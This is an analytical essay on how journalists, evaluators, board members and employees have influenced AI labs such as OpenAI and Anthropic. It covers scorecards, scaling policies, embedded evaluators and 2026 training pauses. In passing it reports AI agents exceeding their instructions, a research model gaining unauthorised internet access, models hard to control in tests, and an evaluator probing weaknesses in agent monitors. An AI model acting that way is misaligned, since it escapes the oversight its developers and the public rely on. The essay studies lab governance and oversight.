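Scorecards could be worthwhile even if a lab's managers ignore them, because other people use them, evidently including journalists. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME on two studies that found the labs' risk management "unacceptable", and Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, covered the December grades for Fortune. Grades help reporters on deadline, who can easily explain that Meta got a D but don't have time to read twelve safety frameworks.

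Some evidence comes from an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and free expression. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen, who read the organisers' internal documents and interviewed people from 11 of the companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information for their own campaigns. Almost any row of an AI scorecard gives campaigners a demand specific enough to check.

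Staff are another possible audience. An employee who proposes an internal audit can point to a competitor that already has one, which weakens the objection that audits are impractical. Stelling and colleagues also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring. No study has measured whether a low safety grade makes researchers turn down a job at an AI lab. If so, the effect would probably be greatest at labs that already score well, since people who care about safety are more likely to apply there.

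Governments have the most power to act on the scores. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a regulator could use a detailed analysis of each framework to see what the company has promised. But the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less. A lab could avoid the risk of being fined for not pausing by writing "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause", and would risk only a lower score from Stelling and colleagues. A law that set a minimum standard for the frameworks would remove much of that incentive, and the scorecards' criteria would be an obvious starting point for drafting it.

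## Case histories: when AI labs changed course or let outsiders in

In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy obtained a seat on OpenAI's board. Unlike a low grade, the seat gave an outsider a say in what the lab did, and it was more formal authority than any campaigner or evaluator has had since.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with a larger offer. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation would give $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy got no shares and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for serious study of future policy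 problems and more research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend).

It wasn't obvious whether Open Philanthropy would influence OpenAI or the other way round. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted the foundation's endorsement as a safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

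Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant partly by whether it had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. When OpenAI listed its directors in early 2018, the three besides Karnofsky were all founders, so he could persuade them but not outvote them. OpenAI already employed Amodei and Christiano, and its leaders seemed to share most of the foundation's values. They might have supported the same safety research without weekly visits from the foundation.

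Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year. On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. As four of the six directors, they had the formal right to dismiss him. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

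This is an extreme case of the gap between formal and real authority that Aghion and Tirole described. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but the staff could quit en masse and Microsoft could hire them. The directors also lacked information. Toner later said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and in March 2024 the company reported the firm's conclusion that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, at a time when many employees were expecting to sell shares at a high price. With better preparation, or a company less dependent on one investor, the same votes might have been enough to keep Altman out. Still, the episode shows that a right to decide can fail when someone uses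 it against the wishes of nearly all the staff.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Six months later, former employees and a journalist got OpenAI to back down over its exit agreements in under a week. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

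Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

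Press coverage is the obvious cause, and given the timing, it almost certainly at least sped up the change, although Altman said the company had already spent about a month correcting its exit paperwork. OpenAI was also under strain for other reasons. Two leaders of its long-term safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Current employees had just learned that their shares might be at risk, which a company that competes for researchers would have found difficult to leave unresolved even without public concern.

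The demand had all the features that helped campaigners in other industries. It was specific and easy to check, and OpenAI gave up little by agreeing, since by its own account it had never used the clause. The demand also depended on insiders, because Piper would have had nothing to publish without a former employee willing to refuse and others willing to pass on documents.

OpenAI changed one rule, which had governed who could speak, though nothing suggests that its leaders began to weigh risks differently. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of AI labs published an open letter, which would have been more dangerous to sign a month earlier, asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

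### Responsible scaling policies

The outside idea that labs have adopted most widely is the responsible scaling policy, which came about without a vote or a scandal. ARC Evals, a small group that tested AI models and is now called METR, proposed it in 2023. In such a policy, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and which would require it to stop building or releasing more powerful models until the safeguards improve. ARC Evals wanted labs to make these decisions before a finished model and a launch date gave them reasons to be lenient.

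Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. ARC Evals published its own explanation of the idea a week later. OpenAI followed with a policy in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks. The idea is still in use, and METR updated its comparison of what the policies have in common in December 2025.

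Anthropic's own acknowledgement is better evidence of outside influence than most cases offer, but there are reasons to think a similar policy would have appeared anyway. In March 2023 Anthropic had already said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies. ARC Evals also had ties to Anthropic, as it belonged to a research centre founded by Christiano, who had worked with Anthropic's founders at OpenAI. The group probably supplied the form and some of the content of a policy that Anthropic was already looking for.

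The best sign that a policy affected a decision is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them but could no longer rule it out. The policy treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, the reverse of what happened at NASA before the Challenger launch. But Anthropic met the matching security standard partly by changing it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that about a week earlier, the company had relaxed the standard so that it no longer had to cover theft by some of its own staff.

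In October 2024, Anthropic announced a rewrite of its RSP. The announcement, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, described a "more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the AI Safety Index found that by mid-2026, Anthropic and other leading labs had weakened their pledges to pause. Competition is the most likely reason, since a lab that pauses alone may achieve nothing except falling behind.

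Outside review grew over the same period. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Signal and Syntax (2026), a revision in April 2026 set out when outsiders can review the company's internal risk reports and gave its independent governance body a bigger role in the process.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on the risk that AI could speed up AI research beyond human control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. So METR, which proposed scaling policies, can now read a lab's private evidence and publicly disagree about whether the lab has reached one of its own thresholds, but Anthropic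 still makes the decision.

Scaling policies have probably changed how labs reason more than anything else outsiders have brought to them. Staff have to say beforehand what would worry them, test for it and write down the result. The weakest part has been the promise about what the lab will do after that, which would also require the lab to give up the most.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research, one of these evaluators, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo argued that no test of a final version could have caught the problem behind that year's attack on Hugging Face, because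 the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay committing the company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

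Anthropic gives its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. A trusted outsider can look at the evidence and report a conclusion. Anthropic was also under public pressure, because reporters had been uncovering a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions every week or two since late August. The September outcry can't have started METR's work at Anthropic, which began on 12 August according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it may have widened the access and made the promise more public. A year of smaller reviews had also given each side time to learn whether it could trust the other.

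Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within them. The company's statement, quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models among these categories.

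OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later. Each has a narrower task, and OpenAI can ask for redactions and a delay before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
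|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| What the lab can redact | Material in categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
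| What the evaluator can't publish | Redacted material; the lab has no veto over publication | Anything learned only from staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it | Results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions and refused confirmations weaken its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

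OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who take part and decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. The restriction on internal models matters most, because a lab's strongest and least tested models are usually the ones it hasn't released, and the public won't hear what Transluce finds out about them.

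METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole but considered it well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Transluce makes the same point about its own pilot, which it calls a first step towards broader access in 2027.

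If the aim is better decisions, though, Goodfire's arrangement has an advantage, because outsiders will work with the people who can fix what they find. That makes it more like the Indian consulting programme than the other arrangements are. The public learns less from it, and Goodfire is less independent to begin with.

### What the first embedded report made public

On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

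In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

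Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying that the missing material could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied that day that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the report, but not keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

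Byrne's argument is strong, since Anthropic had already shown the material to one group of outsiders. The company might reply that METR's staff work on its premises and equipment, whereas a document sent to Parliament is harder to protect. Either way, Anthropic chooses which outsiders see the material, and a parliamentary committee with a serious interest in the answer has so far had to rely on what METR says.

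METR's effort was also small, at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. That is about 12 minutes for each of the company's 5,300 employees, compared with five hours per employee in the Indian factories. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because METR was answering a question while the consultants were retraining whole plants. But a team that size is unlikely to change how a company of thousands makes decisions.

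### "No obligation to listen"

These terms don't let an evaluator stop a release or a training run. The most common complaint about outside testing is that a lab can invite people in and then proceed despite unwelcome findings. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) made this complaint after the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's new model. In six hours, the institute's experts found a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack of this kind they had verified. The institute couldn't properly test that version before the release.

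OpenAI seems to have acted on the finding. By its own account, six hours of outside work led it to repair a dangerous fault, which is a good result for so little work by the standards of this field. The complaint is that OpenAI alone decided whether the repair was good enough, and nobody independent could check.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic answers the wider complaint by saying that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This has some merit, because if an evaluator could approve a release, the lab could blame the evaluator when the release went wrong. The science may also be too weak to support binding verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model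 might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough to verify.

These arguments count more against giving METR a veto today than against anyone ever having one. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank examiner reports to an authority that can give the bank orders. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has, and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Apollo Research, a willing evaluator, shares part of this worry. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions.

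An evaluator who can publish still has some power, because ignoring a published warning is embarrassing for a lab and could become expensive in court. How much power depends on what the evaluator may reveal. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. The evaluators seem to have bargained fairly well. None of them won the right to publish everything, but METR, Apollo and Transluce can all say when a restriction has damaged their conclusions, which makes it harder for a lab to redact bad news unnoticed.

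Evaluators can also be useful without any power, if they find something that the lab wants to know. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. Security teams want to fix such weaknesses, so the lab and the evaluator had almost the same aims. A recommendation to delay a profitable model would be a much harder test, and the embedded evaluators haven't yet faced such a test in public.

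### Anthropic's leaked bill

The day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called this provision "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it.

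The backlash was the stated reason for the change, and it came quickly. But people who circulate a draft bill expect to revise it, and Anthropic may have found the wording as clumsy as its critics did. The company also needed allies to pass any bill, and it had annoyed many of the natural ones. Its concession was about how precisely one provision was drafted. The critics' objections to the licensing and court provisions were about how much power the government should have, a larger disagreement that is harder to resolve with better wording.

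In early December, Amodei published five principles for AI safety legislation. White told the British committee that they include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) to keep humans involved in development. That sounds more demanding than the leaked draft. The October criticism may have contributed, but METR's estimate had also come out in the meantime, and White said Amodei's earlier call to slow down was a response to the accelerating pace of AI progress. Outsiders can't separate these influences without knowing what Anthropic's policy staff were already planning.

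### OpenAI's pauses in training

Campaigners have spent years asking labs to stop training, and in 2026 OpenAI briefly paused some of its training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

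OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes the September pause to an internal incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The changes that followed closely addressed that fault. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These specific engineering measures, and the decision to leave its best models idle for eleven days, suggest that OpenAI was not mainly concerned with appearances.

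OpenAI was still under outside pressure. Congress had held a briefing on loss-of-control incidents on 15 September, with OpenAI among those represented, and Altman had made his pledge about evaluators three days earlier. This pressure probably didn't cause the pause, but without it OpenAI might have fixed the fault with a shorter interruption and kept it quiet.

The August case is more mixed. Cotra says it followed a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved, and notes that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning. The incidents began as technical failures, but one of the victims was Hugging Face, an outside company, so OpenAI could not have treated the matter as purely internal.

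No outsider had a right to order either pause. OpenAI's managers could act without anyone's permission, learned of the fault early and could see that it was real. Outside groups usually have none of these advantages. The hunger strikers of 2025 had asked for far more, an end to the race, and could point only to harm that hadn't happened yet.

### Votes, access and publicity

| Episode | What outsiders had | What changed |
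|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board seat | A right to decide, shared with other directors | Altman's dismissal, reversed within five days |
| Exit agreements | Publicity, with help from insiders | One rule about former staff |
| Scaling policies | A proposal, and later a right to see some risk reports | How labs test models and plan safeguards; the pledges to pause later weakened |
| Embedded evaluators | A right to see, within limits | What outsiders can learn; no known effect yet on a release |
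| Leaked bill | Publicity | A promise to rewrite the part on state laws |
| Training pauses | Publicity, in the background | Two short pauses and new containment rules |

The strongest right, a board seat, produced the least lasting change, but one dramatic failure is weak evidence of what a board seat can do in quieter years. Publicity worked fastest, on narrow points where the lab gave up little. The right to see what a lab is doing is too new to judge.

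Only two of the episodes seem to have changed how a lab reasons. One was the adoption of scaling policies, which made staff commit in advance to what would count as a warning sign. The other was OpenAI's September pause, after which the company introduced safety cases. These are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, and they put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The safety-case rule, if OpenAI applies it strictly, is a larger change than anything campaigners have obtained from the company by asking.

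Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries had used safety cases for decades before OpenAI took an interest in them, and AI safety researchers had recommended them to the labs well before 2026. Embedded evaluation has a similar history, since evaluators had argued for deeper access before the incidents that made the labs grant it. Outsiders may therefore have the most influence on a lab's reasoning when they have a usable method ready before something goes wrong there. This inference rests on a few cases, and it would be easy to find others where a method was ready and nobody adopted it.

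These six cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because each became known for its visible result. Suppose outsiders made 200 serious attempts to change a lab's decisions and 10 succeeded. If writers recorded eight of the successes and only four of the failures, readers would find 12 cases with a success rate of 67%, when the true rate was 5%. Most failures go unrecorded, because nobody has a reason to write about an unanswered email or a polite meeting that changed nothing. Some successes also go unrecorded, such as when an adviser quietly talks a manager out of a risky plan.

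The cases aren't independent either. All six centre on OpenAI or Anthropic, METR appears in two, and the cases about evaluators and pauses both followed the incidents of 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese labs might respond differently.

To calculate a proper rate, somebody would need to list attempts before knowing their results. Embedded evaluators are well placed to start such a list. Transluce has already committed to reporting each request for access and OpenAI's answer. If evaluators also reported each recommendation and the lab's answer, then recorded a year later which ones the lab had carried out, outsiders would have their first real measure of how often a lab acts on recommendations.

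## What people in and around AI labs report

Until an evaluator keeps that kind of record, the best information on what happens to advice inside a lab comes from people who work there or know those who do. Most of them have something at stake. Current staff usually hold shares, former staff may have left angry, and outsiders who write about the labs often want them to slow down. Still, they can describe things that no scorecard would show, such as why a researcher drops a project before anyone has objected to it.

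### Whether a lab could stop in time

In 2023, a manager on the small team behind LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked people at the labs how they would carry out a plan that some of them favoured. Under this plan, a lab would use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Before each step, its leaders would ask whether the next system was safe to run, and would halt the project indefinitely if they couldn't answer. The manager was an outsider who wanted AI development to slow down.

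The researchers and middle managers at the labs agreed that this would be hard to organise, but felt less urgency about it. The manager had the impression that they put it among their top seven priorities, when it needed to be in the top three, because a company that names ten top priorities will neglect most of them.

They also disagreed about hiring, safety processes and pausing. The manager thought a lab that hires people who don't believe in the danger can't rely on them during a pause, because they may leave and do the same work for a less careful competitor. Staff who have met many pointless rules will look for ways round a new one. A leader who stops a project has to give its staff something else to do, because otherwise they worry about losing their jobs or quietly carry on with work that makes models more capable. The manager had seen leaders put off decisions they knew were right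 because the conversation would be awkward.

The manager cited a group of five hospitals in Iowa as evidence that such habits take years to change. The group reported that it took about eight years to bring down its rate of serious safety events. Hospitals can at least see when they have harmed a patient. A reader added a second-hand story about a high-security laboratory that handled the Covid virus. Its scientists had passed a month of safety training, but when their protective suits signalled that a filter needed replacing, they often decided it could wait.

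OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a lab with thousands of staff can stop some of its training. But both ended within about two weeks, and the manager's hardest case was a pause that nobody knew how to end. Another reader proposed copying companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars, where a separate team, often larger than the design team, works only on finding faults. A lab could set up such a team without first persuading every engineer to care about safety, but its leaders would still have to act on what the team found.

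### Responsible staff in an irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* explains how a company could take risks that nearly all its staff would reject. A company that cares only about money can't lose more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for it. If its value is proportional to its market share, it would choose a 10% chance of destroying the world over a certain loss of 20% of its market share, because it would lose 10% of its value on average instead of 20%.

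Selective hiring could produce this result without anyone acting in bad faith or changing their mind. Suppose five applicants put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%, and the true figure is 10%. If only the two least worried join, the average estimate inside the company is 3.5%. Staff who do see the danger may also expect the company to replace anyone who refuses to help, and so see no point in refusing unless others do too. Or the danger may be clear only to someone who knows three facts, each known to a different team.

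The essay offers these as possibilities, not as a description of any lab. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who takes the risk of extinction seriously, replied with guesses about which of them are real. Gao thinks selective hiring is real, but that applicants do much of the selecting. Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and the employees who care most about it often find the work stressful and leave. Gao guessed that the vast majority of the company's staff didn't consider extinction a serious possibility.

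Gao thought deliberate secrecy between teams had made little difference so far. In a big company, teams don't talk to each other unless somebody makes an effort, and even when they do, changing what they work on takes a lot of effort from higher up. Gao also didn't think OpenAI made a habit of firing people for their concerns. Gao knew of one dismissal that might count, though the circumstances were complicated, and said most of the others who left had felt unhappy or sidelined. Work with an obvious use gets the resources, so alignment research does much better if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

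Gao said that keeping a shared culture takes constant effort once a company has more than ten people, a lower threshold than the rule of thumb's few dozen. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year Gao was there, and recruits from Google and Amazon tended to cluster together and keep their old employers' habits. This is one employee's impression, but it adds a cause that the models of control loss leave out. A company can lose its culture by hiring quickly, even if it adds no layers of management.

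A reader objected that OpenAI was not an ordinary company whose staff had few opinions about its future. If worried applicants stay away and worried employees feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out. That seems true whether or not anyone intended it. Outside critics add to this effect each time they persuade a worried researcher not to join a lab, because the lab's average employee is then a little less worried.

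Other staff may accept the risk as the lesser evil because they believe that if their company went bankrupt, a less responsible one would take its place. One commenter thought this reason was at least as important as the essay's mechanisms. They found it worrying that people at so many different labs believe this, since it can't be true of the least responsible lab.

### What ten worried employees could do

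In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris considers a lab where only ten people are seriously concerned that its models might work against it. The ten have some freedom but little political capital, and the company tolerates them as long as that is easier than firing them. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which develops safety methods for labs like this, and so has an interest in showing that such a group could use its methods.

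Their safety measures therefore have to be cheap and can't make anyone else's work harder, or the company will drop them. Shlegeris imagines the group having about 3% of the company's computing power. He thinks ten thoughtful people could use it to reduce the danger substantially, for example by gathering evidence of risk or making it harder for a model to escape.

The most serious objection is that siloing could stop even low-effort measures. If information doesn't move between teams, the ten can't inspect risky projects themselves. They have to persuade a busy person on each project to do it for them, even for a measure that seemed to need no effort. A commenter with experience at Google said siloing can happen without any company planning it, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. The commenter would bet that more staff at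 Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree.

The same commenter thought that almost every useful measure affects other people's work, and that the group would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. But they agreed that the group could do something useful with that amount, such as checking records of how the company had used its own models. On this view, a small minority can catch some problems after they happen but will struggle to change how other teams work.

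### What staff can publish and say

A reader of the essay on irresponsible companies also asked how often a lab's risk teams soften their reports for colleagues elsewhere in the company. Prendergast's model of yes men predicts that they would, but the reader's question isn't evidence that they do. There is better testimony about what happens to research before a lab releases it.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named for fear of professional retaliation, described the company's review process. Policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Researchers came to expect this, and some decided not to start work they might never be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said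 that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this would be harder now. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds many outside safety groups. This funding is a reason for some caution about how the witnesses were selected, but not for thinking they are lying.

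If the account is accurate, the published research gives outsiders an overly reassuring picture. Suppose a lab's researchers make ten reassuring findings and ten worrying ones, and publish eight of the reassuring ones and four of the worrying ones. Outsiders will see two reassuring findings for every worrying one, even if each paper is accurate.

Staff face similar limits when they speak in public. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind said in an online debate that a company's communications department often wants the right to edit a podcast before its release, and that an employee who causes trouble is more likely to lose permission to give interviews than to lose their job. The researcher accepted this as normal for a large company and worried more that senior figures would come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher recalled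 a vague fear of speaking publicly, which persisted even when they didn't much mind whether they stayed at OpenAI. In hindsight, they thought there was often nothing specific to fear.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many lab employees were speaking openly. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development once AI can automate that development. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, later put the number of signatories at about 1,337. The DeepMind researcher had once said it would be a shock if even 50 lab employees publicly asked for all the labs, including their own, to be shut down.

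The July statement asks for much less than that. It calls for tools that would make a slowdown possible but doesn't ask any lab to slow down yet, on the grounds that no company or country wants to do so alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so it wasn't a staff protest against lab leaders. Gao also signed, commenting that the world was in "a deadly race". Even if all 1,337 signatories had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have been only about one in seven of the two companies' employees, though people who didn't sign may have agreed.

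In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports this and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they trusted themselves more than their competitors.

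Two Anthropic employees supported parts of Coxon's account without resigning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees are the most concerned, and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

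If Marks is right, better arguments about the danger would have little effect on the leaders of these companies, because they already accept those arguments but expect to lose ground if they act alone. Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests the same, but his account of OpenAI suggests that arguments could have more effect there.

Readers have reasons to discount some of these statements. A lab gives up very little by asking a government to make a slowdown possible, and a warning about the power of its models may also impress customers and investors. Axios quotes a post on X by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid their lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful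 model on 28 August, about a week before Pachocki's essay. This doesn't prove that Pachocki was insincere, since someone competing with other labs can want them all to stop and still keep going. Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as publicity for his employer.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said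 it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Employees at more than one lab also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark about senior staff. Both could be true if executives worry about AI in general but hear only a diluted version of what a particular model did last week, as the theory of control loss would predict. The anonymous sources may also have been unhappier than most of their colleagues. Two dozen people would be a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff even if they all worked there, and readers can't tell how many do.

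### Reasoning from inside, incentives from outside

A 2026 essay by a researcher outside the labs proposes a division of labour, because insiders are better placed to improve how a lab reasons and outsiders to improve its incentives. The essay is mainly about labs that won't take reasonable precautions by default but do employ perhaps 10 to 30 people who care about safety. Those employees would explain the risks to the lab's leaders, and outsiders would explain them to governments and the public.

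Insiders are better placed to improve a lab's reasoning because they know how it trains its models and can talk to the people who decide. Changing the lab's incentives is easier from outside, since it often means opposing the lab. Employees who do that risk losing their jobs and shares, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. The public may also doubt their neutrality. Some insiders can still apply pressure by threatening to leave if their skills are valuable enough, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced Altman's return.

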